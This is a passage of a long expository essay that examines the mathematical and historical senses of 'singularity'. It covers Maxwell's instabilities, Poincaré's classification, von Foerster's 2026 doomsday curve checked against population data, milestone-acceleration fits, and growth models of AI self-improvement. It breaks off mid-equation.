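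Growth to infinity can be quite insensitive to small causes. Under dx/dt = x², raising the starting value from 1 to 1.000001 makes x reach infinity only about a millionth of a time unit sooner. An observer with poor instruments could therefore forecast that singularity very well.

If the ball starts at a random place between −1 and +1, the chance that it lies within a millionth of the ridge, Maxwell's singular point, is only one in a million. But a landscape has many ridges, and a person may reach several singular points in a lifetime, at different times from everyone else. There is therefore no reason to expect a single singularity, in Maxwell's sense, that everyone shares.

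### Poincaré's node, saddle, focus and centre

In 1881 the mathematician Henri Poincaré published a classification that shows which kinds of singular point behave like a watershed. *La théorie qualitative de Poincaré et le problème de l'intégration* (Gilain, 2019) traces his work to earlier French research on differential equations and to astronomy. Poincaré hoped to find out whether the solar system, Maxwell's model of stability, was in fact stable, and in 1886 he still thought the answer was very distant.

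Suppose two quantities, x and y, change at rates X and Y, which depend on x and y. The ratio Y/X gives the direction of the path through each point. Where both rates are zero, the ratio is 0/0, so the direction is undefined and the point is singular. Near such a point, the motion usually consists of parts that grow or shrink like e^(λt), and the two values of λ determine the point's type.

| Type | Paths near the point | Values of λ | Example |
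|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Infinitely many run into the point, or out of it | Real, same sign | dx/dt = x, dy/dt = 2y |
| Saddle | Two curves pass through it; the other paths approach and then turn away | Real, opposite signs | dx/dt = x, dy/dt = −y |
| Focus | Paths spiral into it or out of it | Complex, not purely imaginary | dx/dt = x − y, dy/dt = x + y |
| Centre | Paths form closed loops around it | Purely imaginary | dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x |

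The saddle, which Poincaré called a *col* (mountain pass), fits Maxwell's idea best. It can draw a system in from a distance and then send it in one of two opposite directions, depending on a tiny difference in where it started. In the table's example, suppose one system starts at x = 0.000001, y = 1 and another at x = −0.000001, y = 1. Both head almost straight for the singular point, and after 6.9 time units each is within 0.0015 of it. They then separate, and by 13.8 units one is at x = 1 and the other at x = −1.

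An outward node resembles a rounded summit. A tiny push there also decides which way a ball rolls, but no path leads up to the summit, so the ball has to start near it. At an inward node or focus, small differences die away. At a centre they stay small, as in a pendulum without friction. The centre is an exceptional case, and *Can a Fingerprint be Modelled by a Differential Equation?* (2018) sets it apart from the other three because its values of λ have no real part. Even slight friction turns the pendulum's centre into an inward focus.

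One of Poincaré's examples, which Gilain describes, shows that instability alone does not give small causes large effects. Paths spiral out from a focus at the origin, but they all wind towards the same circle of radius 1. A small difference at the start affects where on the circle the system is at a given moment, but not which circle it ends up on. A small difference does change the outcome near a second circle, of radius 3. A system that starts just inside it winds inwards to the first circle, while one that starts just outside moves away without limit. Apart from one node, this second circle consists of the paths that lead into a saddle.

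Poincaré also proved that saddles are to be expected. He projected the paths from the plane onto a sphere and found that, if there are no centres, the total number of nodes and foci is always two more than the number of saddles. A system with a total of twelve nodes and foci on the sphere must therefore have ten saddles.

### What Maxwell claimed about free will

Maxwell gave the will very little room, writing that nobody would assign it "a more than infinitesimal range". He described believers in free will as holding that at some watersheds the self alone determines the outcome, and determinists as holding that earlier conditions always determine it. In the essay he did not choose between the two doctrines or claim that physics proves free will. He concluded only that studying instabilities more, rather than mainly stable systems, might help physicists to remove a "prejudice in favour of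 determinism".

But sensitivity to small causes is compatible with determinism. Under dx/dt = x, each starting position leads to exactly one path. The ball at +0.000001 must go right, even if nobody can measure its position. Maxwell partly anticipated this objection by asking who is meant to know the causes and deduce the effects. A human observer cannot do so in unstable cases, and Maxwell refused to argue from what God might know. His reply is enough to defend the modest conclusion, because successful predictions about planets are weak evidence about systems in which nobody can make such predictions. But it gives no reason to think that the self decides anything at a watershed.

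A further difficulty is that the will would need some energy, however little, to nudge the ball. *The Boussinesq Debate* (2015) relates that the French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq offered a way round this in 1877. He showed that some differential equations have more than one solution from the same starting conditions, so the will could choose between them without exerting any force. In an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, Maxwell called this much better than suggesting that there is "something loose about the laws of nature". But he added that it worked only if certain constants of the motion had mathematically exact values, which he expected to prove "very expensive".

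The best-known modern example is a dome that the philosopher John Norton devised. *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) gives the equation for a particle sliding on it as d²r/dt² = √r, where r is the distance from the top. A particle at rest at the top can stay there forever, or it can slide off at any time T, following r = (t − T)⁴/144. The equation does not determine T.

By contrast, the closer the watershed ball starts to the ridge, the longer it takes to leave, and if it starts exactly on the ridge it never leaves. Maxwell defined a system as unstable if an infinitely small difference can produce a finite one in a finite time. Read strictly, this definition fits the dome but not the ball. His phrase about influences too small for "a finite being" to take account of fits both.

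The dome needs a perfectly shaped, rigid and frictionless surface, and Boussinesq thought that no real dome could behave in this way. Researchers are still examining the idealisations, and *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (2026) considers bodies of finite size instead of point particles. Even if the laws of motion left some outcomes open, that would not show that a will settles them.

### From chaos theory to technological forecasts

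Maxwell's 1873 talk only partly anticipates modern chaos theory, although a Princeton University page that excerpts it as *Essay on Determinism and Free Will* credits it with the theory's essential ideas. In a chaotic system, small differences typically keep growing, whereas Maxwell's singular points are isolated and the system is predictable between them. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that rounding the numbers in a weather model eventually produced a quite different forecast, although the model was not at a singular point.

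In systems theory, "singularity" has a looser meaning: any critical condition in which a relatively small change can have disproportionate or irreversible effects. People apply the term to companies, ecosystems, revolutions and financial manias. "Relatively small" is a much weaker condition than "too small to notice". If one large bank's failure brings down a financial system, the cause is small beside its effects, but everyone can see it. An observer could in principle foresee many of these tipping points, unlike Maxwell's singular points.

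In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood connects Maxwell's essay with forecasts about AI. He expects machines that surpass human intelligence to cause an abrupt change whose outcomes are practically unforeseeable, and he cites the watershed to show how uncertainty can grow from tiny beginnings. He concludes that people must act before they can no longer influence the change.

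Wood expects unpredictability mainly for a different reason, which is that such machines would have ideas and intentions that people cannot conceive of. His comparison with a nuclear bomb on a random trigger involves a third kind of unpredictability, in which the outcome is certain and only the timing is unknown.

The watershed does support his call for early action, provided the person pushing the ball knows which direction leads to which valley. If the ball is within 0.000001 of the ridge, a push of 0.00001 towards the preferred valley is enough, even if that person cannot tell which side the ball is on. Once the ball is 0.1 down the wrong side, bringing it back over the ridge takes a push ten thousand times as large. For a new technology, the right direction may be the hardest thing to find out.

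## The singularity as a date on a growth curve

Maxwell's singular points can come at any moment of a person's life, and nobody could predict one. Writers on technology usually trace their own use of the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to create game theory and the modern computer and who died in February 1957. Their evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a tribute by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which he wrote made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

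The wording is Ulam's. He put quotation marks around von Neumann's previous remark, about how humanity's interests might change, but not around this one. He did not date the conversation or mention which of them brought up the word. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in Ulam's first draft, which he sent on 30 December 1957, warning that he had written it "in haste". Later writers often credit the words to von Neumann directly. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis does so in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), and argues that the mention of an "appearance" hints at an illusion, though one word of a paraphrase is weak evidence for that.

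It is also unclear whether "essential" had its technical meaning. Both men knew that a function behaves far more wildly near an essential singularity than near a pole, the kind of singularity that 1/(1 − t) has at t = 1. Ulam added that von Neumann liked to comment on history with "a mathematician's formulation", and compared his political forecasts to analytic continuation, which extends a function beyond the region where it was first known. But the technical meaning fits the rest of the sentence badly. Ever faster progress suggests a pole at least as much as an essential singularity, and neither prevents analytic continuation, because a path in the complex plane can go around an isolated point. The everyday meaning, "fundamental", seems likelier, though the word may also have been a private joke.

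### Doomsday on a Friday

Ulam's sentence names no quantity that becomes infinite and no date. Two years later the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois supplied both. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that people are different because they communicate. Animals that cannot do so compete with one another, but people can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people might then mean faster growth per head. They wrote this as

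dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is 1, this is the squared rule, which leads to infinity in a finite time. The general solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the date of the infinity, which they called "doomsday".

They then searched the literature for estimates of world population, discarded those that seemed to be copies of others, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

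N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way in the date and a typical error of about 7% in the population. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic.

The decimal .87 puts the date in the middle of November 2026. The 13th was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and that the margin of error was too large to support it.

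It is harder to judge how seriously the three meant the rest. In their subtitle, they predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and found that the population would have been a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Yet they also claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They thought technology would keep feeding everybody for at least three more generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

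They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding the population steady. In 1960 this would have required cutting the average family to just above two children. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), takes this discussion as proof that von Foerster did not expect a doomsday in 2026. That seems right, since there would be little point in proposing a way to control something unavoidable. But many readers took the date literally, including journalists at Time magazine, who called him "the latest to cry extinction of the human race" in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*.

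### When population left the curve

The date has passed. The table compares the formula's mid-year population figures with United Nations estimates for the same time of year, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise says the formula held until the 1990s.

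The population's growth rate had fallen below the formula's about twenty years earlier, by the mid-1970s. The formula's rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining before the singularity, so it rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977 and almost 4% in 2000. The real rate was above 2% in the 1960s but then fell. The population stayed above the formula's figure for so long only because it had built up a lead of about 12%. Anyone who checked the formula against the size of the population alone would have thought in 1990 that it was working well.

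By the end of 2024, with two years left, the curve required the population to grow by half its size each year. That is biologically impossible: it would take a baby a year from every woman and girl alive, and no deaths. The crowding would have come very late, since the formula does not reach one person per square metre of land until about eleven hours before the end.

Growth slowed because people had smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have just over two now, close to the number that von Foerster and his colleagues recommended. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation doesn't, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by urging people to have fewer. Birth rates fell without a peoplo-stat, however. Modis says China was the only country to impose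 birth limits nationwide by law, and thinks rising living standards mattered more because they gave people things they would rather do than raise children.

In the days before 13 November the mathematician Sarah Hart discussed the prediction on BBC radio, as she recounts in *News just in* (2026), and the Swiss site Watson checked the formula against UN data in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen* (2026). Gibbs noted that by then people in many countries were worried about too few births.

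### Why the curve had fitted

A curve that describes two thousand years of history this well calls for an explanation. The best-known one comes from the Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen sets out their model in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, technology limits the number of people the world can support to bT, and the population grows until it nears that limit. In the second, technology improves at a rate proportional to both the technology already available and the number of people who might invent something.

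If the population stays close to its ceiling, N is about bT and can grow only as fast as the ceiling rises. That rate is b times cNT, or about cN². The squared rule and its infinity therefore follow from two ordinary assumptions, that food limits population and that people have ideas. Heylighen reports that the model explains over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962.

The model's link between output and population broke once people could afford more children but chose not to have them, and N stopped following the ceiling. Technology went on improving, but the gains went into longer and richer lives. The model reaches infinity only if extra output keeps producing extra people. That had happened for most of history, but it ended within a few decades. No one could have predicted this change from the population figures before 1960. The title of the blogger Scott Alexander's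 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, recorded by SSC Podcast (2019), dates the change to the year the paper appeared.

Heylighen suggests that the feedback may be continuing in another form. Healthier and better-educated people each invent more, so "human potential" might still be growing hyperbolically even though the population is not. He concedes that human potential is hard to measure. Without a measure, researchers cannot check this version against data as they can the original.

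### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known dated forecast in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the singularity in 2045. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each advance provides better tools for making the next, so technological progress is exponential, with an exponent that slowly rises. He accepts that any one technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that another then takes over.

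Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so the curve alone does not give a date for the singularity. Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He picked the year in which, by his projections, the amount of machine intelligence created would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If that amount doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would have made the date ten years earlier. An exponential curve also has no "knee", a moment when it suddenly turns upwards, although Kurzweil writes of one. Modis points out that the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph.

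Kurzweil also plotted great events in the history of the universe, from the formation of the galaxy to the present, against the time from each to the next. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed one of these lists, whose dates Kurzweil had taken from Modis. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he turned each gap upside down, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. He then looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit and arrived at

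rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This growth is hyperbolic, and its curve has a vertical asymptote at 2029. The curve gives about one milestone a century in 1829, 200 years before that date, and about one a millennium in the year 29, 2,000 years before it. Panov's list, which he drew up independently and which starts at the origin of life, gives a date of 2027. Korotayev takes the lists' agreement with each other and with von Foerster's curve as a sign of a general law governing the growth of complexity on Earth.

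Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential, and the criticism is correct if the horizontal axis is time. But the growth is exponential if the axis counts milestones. In Korotayev's formula, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time remaining until the singularity, so the rate roughly doubles with every milestone. Each doubling takes about half as long as the previous one, which makes the growth hyperbolic over time.

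The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be perfect), but this is weaker support for the date than it seems. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 changes the time between it and a milestone 10,000 years ago by less than 0.2%, so almost all of the milestones fit either date about equally well. The date depends on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge.

### Hindsight and earlier observers

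Modis himself doubts whether the crowding of milestones is real. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he argues that this alone could produce the whole pattern. When a woman told him he should have included Facebook among his milestones because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anybody would know in a thousand years what Facebook was.

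The arithmetic supports him. A chronicler might remember one great event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000, one from 1,000 and so on. The gaps are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years, which is exactly the hyperbolic pattern, and the singularity falls in the chronicler's own lifetime. A chronicler in any century would get the same result, even if history had never sped up. Modis counted his years back from 2000, and a singularity in 2029 is about as close to that date as one could expect from a list that starts ten billion years earlier.

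If forgetting produces the pattern, people in the past should have found earlier dates. A rough check using Modis's list is to take the last three milestones before a given year and assume that every later gap shrinks in the same proportion as the last one did.

| Observer's year | Last three milestones (approximate dates) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Writing (2900 BC), democracy (440 BC), fall of Rome (560) | 1235 |
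| 1500 | Democracy, fall of Rome, printing (1461) | about 9900 |
| 1925 | Printing, steam engine (1777), electricity (1900) | 1978 |
| 1975 | Steam engine, electricity, transistor (1950) | 1984 |
| 2000 | Electricity, transistor, Internet (1995) | about 2400 |

A fit to the whole list would vary less than these fits to only three points. Still, three of the five observers would have expected a singularity that did not come. The list also favours the forecasters, because Modis compiled it from a modern viewpoint. A scholar at Charlemagne's court would have included more events from the centuries just before his own, and would probably have found a date even closer to his own time.

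Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not specify whether these predictions would have been too early or too late. Each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, as is the ten-year error in their own forecast, made 67 years ahead. The errors shrink mainly because the date is closer, and they would also shrink if doomsday never came.

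The date calculated from population figures has also moved, even though hindsight doesn't affect those figures as it does milestones. On a hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 1, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by the growth rate. The early 1960s rate of about 2.2% gives 45 years, or a date around 2008. Today's rate of about 0.85% gives a date around 2143. Heylighen also lists an estimate of 2052, give or take ten years, which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published in 2001 after fitting population, economic and financial data together.

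A better test would use a record of inventions that nobody selected for importance afterwards. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto found that US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially since then, with no sign of an approaching infinity. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of innovation because they also reflect changes in law and in what companies find worth protecting. But they do not show the twentieth-century acceleration one would expect from the milestone lists.

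### Modis's S-curve and the missing milestones

Modis thinks that the acceleration, if it is real, is the first half of an S-curve. The standard example is the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest at the midpoint and then slows towards a ceiling. By his calculation, the gap between a logistic curve and an exponential one reaches 15% only when growth is about 13% of the way to the ceiling, so early data cannot show which curve a process is following.

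To apply this to history, he collected 302 events from 15 timelines and merged them into 28 clusters. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, a shorter gap means a larger change. He fitted two curves to the changes, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of logistic growth. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, which he admits is a weak argument.

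He also acknowledges that some of the timelines were not independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that one came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet.

The two fits give different forecasts. The exponential puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite within a year after that. The exponential can reach infinity because its variable is the milestone number, not the year. The logistic curve puts the next five milestones in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones due by then on the exponential trend, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, never appeared. He expects the next around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

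This is the fairest test proposed for the milestone curves, because it compares dates fixed beforehand with what happened. It certainly rules out one event every six days. But it has no rule for recognising a milestone. Korotayev's formula, continued from the Internet in 1995, puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A defender could cite the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and could choose from many later AI systems for the other two dates. Modis could answer that these all belong to one development, as he groups radio, electricity and the aeroplane under 1900. Neither side could prove the other wrong, and the advance of AI since his update has made it harder to insist that nothing big enough has happened.

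Modis has also made mistakes with S-curves. He wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it later passed 90%. For world population, he fitted one S-curve to the twentieth century, which shows growth already slowing, and another to the past two thousand years, which levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. The ceiling of an S-curve depends as heavily on the period chosen as the date of a singularity does. Hardly anyone disputes that growth must slow at some point, but evidence for this is not evidence of when it will happen.

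### An infinity that disappears in steps

Bellina and colleagues accept the milestone lists as data but question the infinity. They assume that new things arise by combining existing ones, as when someone builds a new tool from old parts. If M is the number of milestones so far, the number of possible combinations grows roughly exponentially with M. Treating time as continuous, they get

dM/dt = νe^(βM)

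where ν sets the timescale and β measures how much each new milestone adds to the possibilities. Every milestone multiplies the speed by the same factor, e^β. On their fits it raises the speed by 67% for the list that Kurzweil used and by 84% for Panov's. The speed itself then obeys the squared rule and becomes infinite, in 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

The original model, however, moves in steps, each adding some of the possible combinations of what already exists. It therefore stays finite, like the population that breeds only once a year, and the infinity appears only in the continuous version. Bellina and colleagues urge caution about reading a singularity into real systems, which are discrete and finite, and conclude that their fitted values are not useful for long-term prediction.

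But growth is still very fast without the infinity. In the simplest stepwise version, in which every combination becomes a new item, one item becomes 2, then 5, then 36, then about 69 billion. The next number has some 20 billion digits. Whether that would look like a singularity to people living through it depends on how long a step lasts, which the model does not specify.

Bellina and colleagues' comparison of milestones with population is more damaging to the idea of a general law. In von Foerster's curve, the number of people becomes infinite, and their model reproduces this by letting growth depend on pairs of individuals. In the milestone curves, the rate is hyperbolic, and the model needs combinations of every size. The number of milestones grows much more slowly than the rate. On Korotayev's curve, only about 31 more milestones would occur between 1995 and the last second before the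 singularity. Two processes this different can have similar singularity dates by coincidence, or because people compiled both sets of figures in the same few decades.

### A change of regime instead of an infinity

Heylighen interprets the infinity as the point where extrapolation has to fail and the world enters a new phase with different laws. He compares this change to the step from single cells to multicellular organisms, and expects the Internet to link humanity and its technology into a "global brain". He puts little weight on the exact year. Korotayev also sees a turning point, but he finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude, and thinks the date more likely marks the start of a gradual slowdown in development.

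Both readings treat the date as a deadline for some kind of change, much as Ord's does. But the same formula is compatible with both Heylighen's leap to a higher level of organisation and Korotayev's slowdown, which are nearly opposites. Choosing between them requires knowing what drives the growth and what could interrupt it.

The predicted date may also be far from the change itself. The shift to smaller families was a change of regime, and it took world population off von Foerster's curve about fifty years before his date. If the milestone curves describe something real, growth could have departed from them just as early, and 2027 and 2029 could pass as uneventfully as 13 November 2026 did.

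## The singularity as a runaway of machine intelligence

The population and milestone curves extrapolate from records of the past. The statistician I. J. Good argued from a mechanism instead, that of machines designing better machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. His argument takes three lines:

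1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion assumes that the process repeats, a step he did not spell out. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. That successor is a better designer still, so it can improve on anything the first machine could build, including itself.

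Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also answered the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this guess, which assumes that the step from human intelligence to far beyond it is small.

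### Chalmers's version

Chalmers split the argument into stages:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step. He also assumes that no obstacle, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents any of these steps.

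The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children does not make the children cleverer. Nor does copying a brain neuron by neuron more exactly make the copy cleverer than the original. But a learning algorithm can usually be improved, and Chalmers expects AI either to come from an improvable method or to lead to one soon.

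The step to AI++, or superintelligence, needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, his example figure. Starting from human level, the machines reach superintelligence in 49 generations. The thesis therefore only has to hold over a limited range, and nothing has to become infinite.

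But the gains could shrink. Chalmers considers a 10% improvement followed by one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Infinitely many such rounds would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the general point that a system might improve itself infinitely often and still gain only a bounded amount. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes this point in its reply to him.

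Walsh also objects that the argument confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. The objection means that a machine could be superhuman at many tasks without starting an explosion, but it does not refute Good, whose machine by definition surpasses people at designing machines. Chalmers partly anticipates the problem by restating his argument without "intelligence". The restated argument requires only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities then explode only to the extent that they increase with it.

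Neither Good nor Chalmers requires an infinity. Chalmers reserves the "strict" sense of "singularity" for speed and intelligence going to infinity, but uses the word for Good's loop whether or not that happens. His later reply to commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply*, likewise defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) takes it to mean exponential growth, which is not a mathematical singularity either. But *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) reads Good as anticipating a "strong" singularity, in which intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. That reading goes beyond what Good wrote. If the 49 rounds above took a year each and then stopped, human intelligence would still be left far behind.

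### When the equations give an infinity

Researchers who model the loop usually write dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the AI's capability and k is a constant. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. Ord traces how recent models arrive at r. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

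Here L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the positive exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

If AI does the research, however, the labour grows with the technology. If A is the AI's efficiency and C is a fixed stock of computers, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives r = 1 + λ − β, and there is a finite-time singularity if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.1 and the curve reaches infinity. With β = 0.7, r is 0.9 and growth stays slower than exponential. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, since the machines supply more labour without becoming more intelligent.

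The equation also turns any growth faster than exponential into a singularity, because it only allows powers of A. Under other rules, such as dA/dt = A log A, growth is faster than exponential but A never reaches infinity. Ord thinks such a rule is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil also preferred this rule, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

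The roboticist Hans Moravec had looked for the exact threshold for a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Growth is then exponential if their speed is proportional to the amount of knowledge, but there is a singularity if it is proportional to the square of that amount. This surprised him because he had expected such a rule to be tame. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that every power above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be far off. The rule dx/dt = x(1 + log x) does not produce one, but squaring the factor in brackets does. He could continue with logarithms of logarithms, so the threshold is barely above proportional growth.

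Whether growth is above the threshold is a poor guide to its speed. Starting from x = 1, the rule dx/dt = x^1.01 reaches infinity at t = 100, while dx/dt = x(1 + log x) never does. But the second rule passes 10^281 at about t = 6.5, and the first takes until about t = 99.8. Anyone watching both processes for the first 99 units of time would think the second was the explosive one.

Moravec doubted his own starting assumptions, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. In the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes a similar objection by the programmer Hal Finney. Finney expected knowledge to grow more slowly than computing power, because of diminishing returns and the further losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

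### Why the length of each round matters

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. If every round takes the same time, as with the population that breeds once a year, no singularity is possible, however much each round adds.

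Rounds can get shorter, however. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Machine capability passes every finite level before a single date if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no ceiling. Both conditions are needed. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite at that date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds leave it below that ceiling. When both conditions hold, some round takes the machines past any given level, and that round ends before the total time has run out.

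A singularity requires both conditions, no matter how easily one is met, and Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the divide is. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, the first four rounds take about 25 months and raise A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is never a singularity. In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, at which point A becomes infinite, but one second earlier it has gained only about 2,200. The presence of an infinity is therefore a nearly useless measure of how much AI could change the world.

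The best-known version of the loop relies on faster computers. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, every doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The series adds up to 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite. Ord and Chalmers both credit the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, although the series comes from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a machine that thinks faster is not necessarily more intelligent.

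Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Doubling | Finished with no minimum (months) | Finished with a one-month minimum (months) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 47.63 | 48.5 | 128 |
| 8 | 47.81 | 49.5 | 256 |

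With a one-month minimum, only six doublings are complete at 4 years, when the original series reaches infinity. That is a 64-fold gain. A one-day minimum would allow eleven doublings, a 2,048-fold gain. The one-month minimum does not affect the first five doublings, so measuring them could not reveal it. Later growth is still fast, because speed keeps doubling every month, and by the end of the fifth year it has risen 262,144-fold.

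Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more cautious model. Computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and would double every two once the artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number. He let spending on AI enlarge this community, and let the community speed up progress in computing. If c is the size of the whole community, with the human one counted as 1, the two effects combine into

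dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

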